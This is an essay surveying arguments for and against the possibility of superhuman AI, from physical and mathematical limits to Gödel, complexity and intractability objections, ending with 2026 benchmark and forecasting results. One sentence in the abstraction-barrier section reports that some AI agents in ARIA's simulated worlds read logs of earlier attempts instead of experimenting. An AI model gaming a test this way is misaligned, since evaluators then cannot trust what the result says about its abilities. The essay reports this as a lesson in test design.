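Estimates of the brain's computation are much less certain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, and that a requirement above 10^21 was unlikely. If each operation erased one bit, the energy budget would allow seven million times the first figure and seven times the second. But an operation on an ordinary computer erases many bits. At a thousand bits each, the budget would allow seven thousand times the first figure and would fall short of the second.

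On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is therefore far from this physical limit, though on his highest figures it could be close to it. Even a large margin would not prove that greater intelligence is possible, because more computation helps only if there is some way to turn it into better thinking. Nor would it show that engineers will ever build devices that approach Landauer's limit, or that the brain wastes energy, since the brain has to keep its cells alive and send signals reliably through warm, wet tissue. But a very small margin would not show that people are at a ceiling either, because a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. One that used a megawatt would have fifty thousand times as much power as the brain.

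Genewein and colleagues mention other limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. Some problems become impractically hard as they grow, though good approximate solutions often exist. Thinking faster doesn't shorten experiments on living things, economies or the weather. These limits rule out omniscience and omnipotence, but Genewein and colleagues say it's hard to infer from them whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing.

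### AIXI as an upper limit

There is also a mathematical upper limit, at least for intelligence as the Legg-Hutter score measures it. This is the score of the ideal agent AIXI, which Hutter devised. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. After each observation it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened:

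new weight of m ∝ 2^(−K(m)) × P(observations so far, given m)

K(m) is again the length of the shortest program for environment m. Suppose AIXI is watching coin flips and has only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time. The program for the biased coin is three bits longer, so the fair-coin hypothesis starts with 2³, or eight, times the weight. Each head multiplies the relative weight of the biased-coin hypothesis by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. It overtakes the fair-coin hypothesis after four heads in a row, since 1.8³ is about 5.8 and 1.8⁴ is about 10.5.

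AIXI then considers every possible course of action over some period and chooses the one with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight. This rule leads it to give up some reward to learn about its environment if the information is likely to bring more reward later, and to stop exploring once further information would no longer increase its expected total reward.

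No computer can run AIXI. To weigh every hypothesis exactly, a computer would have to know which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. However, recent work extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

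AIXI shows that intelligence, under one precise definition, has a maximum that doesn't depend on human abilities. It doesn't show how far below that maximum people are or how close a physical machine could get. Genewein and colleagues suggest that current methods have something in common with AIXI, because training a model to predict enormous amounts of text rewards it for finding the regularities that simple hypotheses capture. They say this argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

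### From somewhat above human to far above

The arguments so far support the claim that something could be more intelligent than people. They don't establish that anything could be vastly more intelligent, or that it would happen quickly. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is already rising without AI. Average IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers answered that three centuries of this would add 90 points. That might take people to the level of AI+, but it would not put them as far above us as we are above mice.

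Chalmers's argument for superintelligence relies on Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. He restates the argument as a mathematical induction, where δ is the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system in the sequence can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, and enough steps of that size add up to superintelligence, the sequence will produce a superintelligence unless something interrupts it.

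The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that a system's ability to design other intelligent systems grows in proportion to its own intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations there are. Starting from the human level, both sequences rise above it, so the extension premise could be true even if the amplification premise is false.

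Chalmers defends the thesis by observing that fairly small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who helped create the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are convincing. The example shows that talent sometimes matters enormously, but not that returns stay constant over dozens of generations.

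A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley parodied Good's argument by saying that if we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train an even better one, and there would be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this. One reason, Chalmers suggests, is that the brain's limited capacity would bring diminishing returns. AI may be different because each generation can change the system that does the learning. But the parody shows that a process need not explode just because each step improves the ability to take the next.

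### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level, but he thinks the predicted growth is so extraordinary that it needs extraordinary evidence. In Bostrom's mathematical model, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Growth that looks like this for a while usually slows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and the curve implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

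Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Physical resources also run short, since new chip factories cost billions of dollars and transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

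Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but think that AI could more than compensate. Using the same eighteenfold figure, they note that training eighteen times as many human researchers took decades, but running eighteen times as many artificial ones would require only more computing power. They estimate that the effective supply of computing, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so it would increase eighteenfold in little more than a year. This assumes that AI systems can do the work of researchers, and it applies only to the thinking involved in research. More researchers could run more experiments at once, but they couldn't make a month-long experiment finish sooner.

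The transistor figures support Thorstad less clearly than they seem to. Forty-three years of doubling every two years is about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. Companies had to hire more researchers to supply that effort, because better chips don't increase the number of human researchers. If AI systems did the research, each doubling might let the same budget run twice as many, which is far more than the 14% needed. The real figures could be much less favourable, because progress also depends on factories and experiments. But falling research productivity is compatible with accelerating growth if the supply of researchers grows fast enough, and Thorstad would need to show that it won't.

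Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvements. He also notes that chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and finds it hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to measure intelligence by hardware. The chess and Go results are less clear, because their ratings use a logarithmic scale. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. If a program steadily gains 400 points a decade, its odds against any given earlier version grow tenfold every decade, and one could equally well call that exponential improvement.

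The proportionality thesis is hard to assess because nobody knows the right scale for intelligence. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the thesis makes sense only if intelligence has units that can be multiplied. If systems can only be ranked, it is meaningless to say that one is 10% more intelligent than another. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, but they think the thesis is less outlandish than Thorstad suggests. A gain in intelligence could improve design ability indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas, and could take years of trial and error to do so. The thesis also has to hold only for the number of steps needed to reach AI++.

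A slow version like that would avoid many of Thorstad's objections, because most of them concern speed. It would also lack the suddenness that made Good's explosion alarming. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore compatible with machines somewhat more intelligent than any person, and with much more intelligent ones if they take long enough to develop.

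Machines might also get far above the human level without an explosion in the quality of their thinking. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of scientists of the Manhattan Project did in five years. He says it would be many levels beyond us, at least as far as we are beyond dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are beyond mice. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. This route depends on whether the systems can divide up their work and correct one another's mistakes, rather than on the proportionality thesis. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how far a group of near-identical models can outperform its members.

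## Arguments that machines cannot exceed human intelligence

Chalmers's argument fails at its first premise if no machine can match an average person's intelligence, whatever advantages software has over brains. Several writers claim to have shown that such a machine is impossible, or that nobody could build one in practice, and some rely on mathematical theorems. Other critics accept that machines may reach human-level intelligence but doubt they could get far beyond it.

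### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

Gödel's proof shows how to construct such a statement. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which let him express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. For any system F, he could then write an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F did prove G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to denying G. F would then be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, so G is true.

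The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that people are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a mathematician can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as some computer, which corresponds to a formal system F. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning about F and sees that its Gödel sentence, G, is true, but F cannot prove G. She has therefore done something the computer can't, contrary to the supposition. The same steps work against any other computer, so Lucas concludes that no computer could be a complete model of her mind.

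However, Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent. She may have good reason to believe this of a system in a textbook. But F is supposed to capture everything she could ever prove, so it might run to billions of lines, and she would have to establish that no two of its consequences contradict each other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. Experts have misjudged the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege worked for years on axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

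Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion in 1967, which does seem to follow. If a person is a machine, she can't know both which machine she is and that this machine is consistent. In 1994 Penrose tried to reach the stronger conclusion by assuming that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound. Chalmers replied the next year that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not mathematicians are machines.

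Lucas answered the charge that people might be inconsistent by pointing out that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice a contradiction look for the mistake. A program can do that too. Turing had already remarked in 1947 that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent, and that theorems like Gödel's leave open what a machine can do if it is allowed to make mistakes. A program that guesses, checks its guesses and sometimes withdraws them is not the kind of system Gödel's theorem describes.

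People also have blind spots that resemble G. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, yet nobody would conclude that everyone else is more intelligent than he is. Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would show only that for each computer there is some statement that a person can prove and the computer cannot. The computer could still be far better at the mathematics that people actually do, and at everything else. A second computer could also prove G immediately by taking it as an axiom.

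### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the mathematics of complex systems makes human-level AI impossible on a computer, even with better hardware or more data. *Your Book Review* (2023), written by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes their reasoning as follows. To build artificial general intelligence, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence. That system is complex and dynamic, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.

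They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as clockwork. An engineer can consider a clock in isolation, write equations for its parts and predict what it will do. Weather, economies and living things have no fixed boundary. Their behaviour may depend on the distant past, and their average past behaviour may be a poor guide to what they will do next. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because a training set is a sample of past behaviour and people keep doing new things that no past sample represents. According to the review, biologists have mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still can't model its behaviour.

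The worm is good evidence that emulating a brain will be difficult. A wiring diagram leaves out the strength of each connection and much of the chemistry, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. This weakens any argument that relies on emulation to show that machines can match people.

But engineers may not need to emulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of artificial general intelligence covers any system that copes with the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do. This definition concerns only results, so a machine could meet it without working like a brain. The programs that beat the world's best chess players, for example, contain no model of those players' brains. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess is a logic system, with a fixed board and fixed rules, and that the real world is not.

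Language is a better test because it has no fixed board, and because Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastering it is necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. Their book appeared a few months before ChatGPT. By the following year, Astral Codex Ten's reviewer judged that language models had dealt with grammar and were making progress on meaning. These models discuss subjects nobody prepared them for, without simulating any speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this is mastery, but they then have to name something the models can't do, and a later model may do it.

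The journal *Cosmos + Taxis* held a symposium on Landgrebe and Smith's book in 2024. Its introduction, *In Our Own Image* (2024), summarises their claim that mathematics can never "fully" specify or simulate the complexities of the world and of human behaviour. That is probably true, but to conclude that machines cannot exceed human intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would also need to show that human intelligence depends on details that no workable approximation could capture. Forecasters don't fully simulate the atmosphere, yet their approximate models predict tomorrow's weather far better than anyone can by looking at the sky. People get by with partial models too. Nobody can predict in detail what a friend will say over the next hour, and neither person is less intelligent for that.

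Complexity limits what any intelligence can achieve. Even a superhuman planner could not predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year. But Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that complexity may be less of an obstacle to building AI than to guaranteeing that it is safe, since people routinely build complex systems they don't understand.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

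The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, which Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith deny. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues, with a formal proof, that nobody could build a human-like system in a realistic amount of time. It concludes that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which appears similar to a human mind but isn't much like one.

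Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, within a fixed limit on length, that satisfies the following condition with more than negligible probability:

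Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the number of bits needed to describe it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in s. If there are a thousand possible behaviours and ten are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than one over some fixed power of n. van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose this weak requirement. If even this task is intractable, they reason, building real human-like AI from messy data must be harder.

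To prove that it is intractable, they connect it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver of this problem can draw samples from a distribution, each consisting of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. The solver knows that one of two things is true and must determine which: either some short, efficient program always gives the right answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

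Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it several times on the samples, testing each resulting program on fresh samples, and keeping the best. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. If no program beats chance, the best one will fail the test. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so Dr Ingenia has no fast learning method. Intractability matters because the time needed to solve a hard problem can grow explosively with its size. If the work doubled with every extra bit, a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about one second for a 30-bit situation and forty trillion years for a 100-bit one.

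The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the error to a change in the meaning of D. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the task, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer could sample from efficiently. They prove that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have long accepted. This leaves open whether some method can learn the particular distribution that people produce.

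To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level. These tasks are learnable because they have structure, and human behaviour has structure too. Human chess moves, for instance, must follow the rules of chess.

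A learning method can also suit the structure of its task. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their design favours patterns common in photographs. Such a preference is called an inductive bias. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases for human-level AI, but he knows of no proof that none exist.

A defender of the theorem could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include patterns that are impossible to learn, such as the outputs of a good cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually write down the intermediate steps, which makes the pattern easier to learn if the data include them. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a human nor a machine could learn to predict the output, so the machine's failure would not show that it is inferior to people. van Rooij and colleagues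 emphasise that people can deal with an unlimited range of new situations, but this makes human behaviour rich without making it arbitrary.

Children also make it hard to believe that human behaviour is unlearnable. They come to behave like the people around them within about twenty years, partly by observing them, and their brains don't perform astronomical amounts of computation. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find the right inductive biases, so it doesn't support the reply a defender could make, that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years finding a brain that learns so well and engineers might need as long. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, but, as he says, it doesn't show that human-level AI is feasible.

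Being human-like is also different from being more intelligent than humans. A chess program that always finds the best move will often choose one that no person would have played, so it might imitate people badly because it plays better than they do. Even a valid proof that machines can't learn to behave like people would not show that machines can't outperform people.

### The abstraction barrier

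The abstraction barrier is a more modest hypothesis about current models. They learn mainly from human writing, so they acquire concepts that people have already formed. They may be able to recombine these concepts very quickly and with an enormous memory, but be unable to form new ones of the kind that transformed science. Alexander Lerchner, who proposed the idea, bases it on a broader view that computation needs an experiencing agent to connect symbols with the world.

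Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

This is plausible, but it doesn't separate machines from people, because no person alive before Newton could have done it either. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and the progress between them depended on thousands of people, many of whom did experiments. It would be fairer to ask whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did, given the books and observations he had.

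Researchers have begun to train models on old text, though mostly for other reasons. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on books, parliamentary debates, court records and scientific papers printed between 1700 and 1913. The model assigned lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones. It was also given standard tests of language and reasoning, and got 43% of a set of easy school science questions right, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Neither result shows whether a model can form new scientific concepts, but the project shows why that would be difficult to find out.

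One difficulty is that there is little old text to train on. After cleaning their data, Luo and colleagues had about 54 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the nineteenth century, while developers train leading models on trillions. The thought experiment assumes a library of pre-Newtonian writing as large as the modern internet, which doesn't exist. If TypewriterLM failed to anticipate relativity, it might be because it is a weak model, not because models can't form new concepts.

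Later knowledge also leaks into the training text, because libraries add stamps, catalogue notes and modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, a larger model that was supposed to have no knowledge of anything after 1930, could name the president of the United States in 1936. A model with such leaks could appear to discover something it had read. Checking for leaks is also difficult. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840, reports that greater surprise at later events doesn't by itself confirm the cut-off, because other models of old text show the same pattern even when their training text continues past that date.

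*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of discovery, which is whether an AI system can independently rediscover a known scientific breakthrough. If the system requests an experiment that people could have carried out at the time of the breakthrough, a team of experts would supply the result. This removes an unfair feature of the thought experiment, since Newton had astronomical observations and didn't have to work from books alone.

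In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn known discoveries into puzzles with the technical vocabulary removed and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This is much cheaper than training a model on old text, but a model that has read the modern literature may recognise the idea without its usual name. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, avoids this problem by placing AI agents in simulated worlds and asking them to work out the hidden rules by experiment. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of doing new experiments. A simulated world is therefore a good test of discovery only if its designers hide every other source of the answer.

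Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, the generation of new hypotheses to explain something. His example is general relativity. Einstein had few observations that pointed to the theory, so he could not have found it just by summarising data efficiently, which is how some researchers explain creativity. The example shows that discovery can't always come from finding patterns in plentiful data. But Einstein was also resolving a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, which rules this out. A system that can notice contradictions between theories, propose changes and work out their consequences would have at least some of the abilities he used. Tests like the ones above are needed to find out whether language models can do this well enough.

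Systems that learn by acting already go beyond human examples in some domains. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself rather than studying human games. But its designers gave it the rules, and every game ended with a clear result. Scientists have neither advantage, and they often have to invent the quantities they measure. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need to form concepts directly from sensor data and test them against the physical world. In that case, the speed of experiments would partly limit how fast AI advances, but it would not stop AI at the human level.

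Even if the barrier did stop every individual system there, Genewein and colleagues think that collectives of such systems could go much further. Most difficult work uses existing concepts. An engineer designing a better battery seldom needs a new branch of physics, but she might benefit from a result in a field she doesn't follow. A million systems that had each mastered a different speciality could find many such connections and check far more candidate designs than any human team. They would still fall short wherever the solution required a new fundamental concept, as relativity did. So the barrier might leave machines superhuman at most of science and engineering but dependent on people for rare conceptual breakthroughs.

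### Deutsch's universality

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people already have the most general kind of intelligence there is. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone could explain. He draws on the theory of computation, which shows that a simple computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the human brain is universal in this sense, and that creating explanations is a kind of computation. He concludes that a superintelligence could think faster than people and remember more, but could not find an explanation that people were unable to understand. He expects that people could use better technology to make up the difference in speed and memory.

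The doubtful step in Deutsch's argument is from computing to understanding. In Searle's Chinese room, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. The example is relevant here even for someone who rejects Searle's conclusion about computers. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program by hand and get its answer, but she might not understand the answer any better than the man understands Chinese. Deutsch therefore has to show that people can grasp any explanation, not just execute any program.

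He could reply that people extend their understanding by breaking difficult ideas into simpler ones, and nobody has found an explanation that resists this. The history of science is some evidence for his view, since relativity once seemed incomprehensible to most people and universities now teach it to undergraduates. But this evidence covers only explanations that people have found, and we would not expect those to include any that were beyond us. A proof might also have no useful simpler parts, so that understanding it required keeping a hundred thousand interacting conditions in mind at once. A person could check every line of such a proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

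Even if Deutsch is right, the differences he allows are enormous. A problem that would take one person ten thousand years of thought is within human reach in his sense, but no person will ever solve it alone. A mind that worked ten thousand times faster would need a year. In practice, people would say that the machine can solve the problem and they can't.

Memory can matter as much as speed. A researcher who suspects that some combination of facts from a list of a thousand explains a disease would have 499,500 pairs to consider. At one pair a second, without sleep, she would finish in just under six days. If the explanation involves three facts, there are about 166 million combinations, and she would need more than five years. A machine that held the whole list in memory and considered a million combinations a second would finish in less than three minutes. Its answer need not be hard to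 understand. A good researcher would skip most of the combinations, but an intelligent machine could do that too.

These differences could be enough to meet Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence. The threshold gives the human experts ten years, in which twenty thousand of them would do 200,000 years of work. Two hundred copies of a mind at the level of a good expert, each running a thousand times faster than a person, would do as much thinking in one year. To meet the threshold, the copies would also have to cooperate well and avoid waiting for slow experiments. Chalmers doesn't count speed as greater intelligence, so he would still not call the copies more intelligent than people. Deutsch's universality therefore rules out superintelligence only if the term requires thoughts that people could never follow.

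### Machines, current methods and minds in general

Lucas and Penrose direct their argument at computers, as do Landgrebe and Smith. Even if both arguments were right, genetically enhanced people could still be more intelligent than anyone alive today. So could an artificial device that was not a computer, as Chalmers argues in reply to Penrose.

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues covers both present and future methods, but only for the task of learning human behaviour from examples. It doesn't apply to a brain emulation built from scans, or to a program that learns from its own attempts. The abstraction barrier mainly concerns current methods, because a system that formed concepts from its own observations would not depend on those people have written down. Lerchner's broader view, that computation alone cannot discover new concepts, would apply to all computers.

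Only Deutsch's argument applies to every possible mind, including those of aliens and enhanced humans. It gives no reason to think that machines will fall short of people, and Deutsch believes that a computer could run the kind of program that makes people universal explainers. Once such a program existed, its owners could give it more speed and memory than any brain has.

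## Where AI systems already exceed human performance

Machines have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, which shows that greater-than-human performance at those tasks is possible. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

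The chess and Go programs prove that the best human play is not the best possible play, but they do not settle the general question, because each was built for a single kind of task. AlphaFold is also odd to compare with people, since nobody can work out a protein's shape by reading its chemical sequence. It competed with other programs and laboratory equipment, and it was superhuman in roughly the way a pocket calculator is. Language models provide better evidence, because they can attempt many kinds of task that nobody designed them for.

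### Hard problems and unfamiliar games

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a score of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% on a corrected version of the set in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newest model. Vellum, a software company, gives the exact figure as 97.6%.

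OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only seven of those 28, compared with eleven of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The difference may be chance, but an unfair advantage would have produced the opposite pattern. Based on its score, Astra failed at most about one of the 43 problems in the corrected set, so it must have solved nearly all of any that Epoch still withholds.

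These scores have no exact human counterpart. The problem writers know the answers, so even a perfect score would not go beyond human knowledge. But the problems are so specialised that probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them, even with the web search and code that the models are allowed to use. Astra therefore probably has a superhuman range, even if it does not surpass the specialists in each field.

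ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, requires less knowledge. It puts the player into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, to find out by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Before the recent models, the best score by a model was 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under the same conditions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

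When ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that every person solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only two testers finished every level of one game, and three finished every level of another. A score of 62.7% is therefore not necessarily well below human performance.

Astra also scored much higher with a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with the second harness, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so most of its earlier shortfall seems to have come from losing information between steps. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies,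 but the second seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move.

With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This compares Astra with ordinary people, not with the cleverest ones. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

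METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By May 2026 its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks could not give reliable measurements beyond that. The true figure could be much higher, but that would not by itself show superhuman ability, because the model would still fail half the time at tasks of that length, which skilled people can finish.

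### New mathematics

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a math problem that nobody had solved before. The problem is about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. Three other models then solved it too. This is good evidence that models can produce new mathematics, but weaker evidence that they are better at it than people, since some problems stay open because few people have tried them.

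That doubt does not apply to the most famous problems. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system produced a proof that a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues also mention "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Experts have worked on both questions for decades, so a lack of human effort would be a poor explanation for a correct answer to either.

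A single wrong step can invalidate a long proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check is valid however unreliable its author is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since a correct proof of a subtly different statement would also pass. OpenAI has warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

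The Lean proofs are therefore much stronger evidence than the other manuscripts, and the Navier–Stokes result should be treated as a claim until a proof checker or independent specialists confirm it. The number of manuscripts matters less, because many correct but minor theorems might show only that a machine works fast. A correct answer to even one question that the best specialists had tried and failed to answer would show that the machine can do something they could not.

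### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is the right thing to measure. In their 2025 essay, as quoted by a reader on their website, AI Snake Oil, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They were especially confident that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of forecasters with simple automated tools.

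In *ForecastBench* (2024), a test made up entirely of questions about the future, expert forecasters beat the best language model. In February 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, according to the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had caught up with "superforecasters", the people with the best records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

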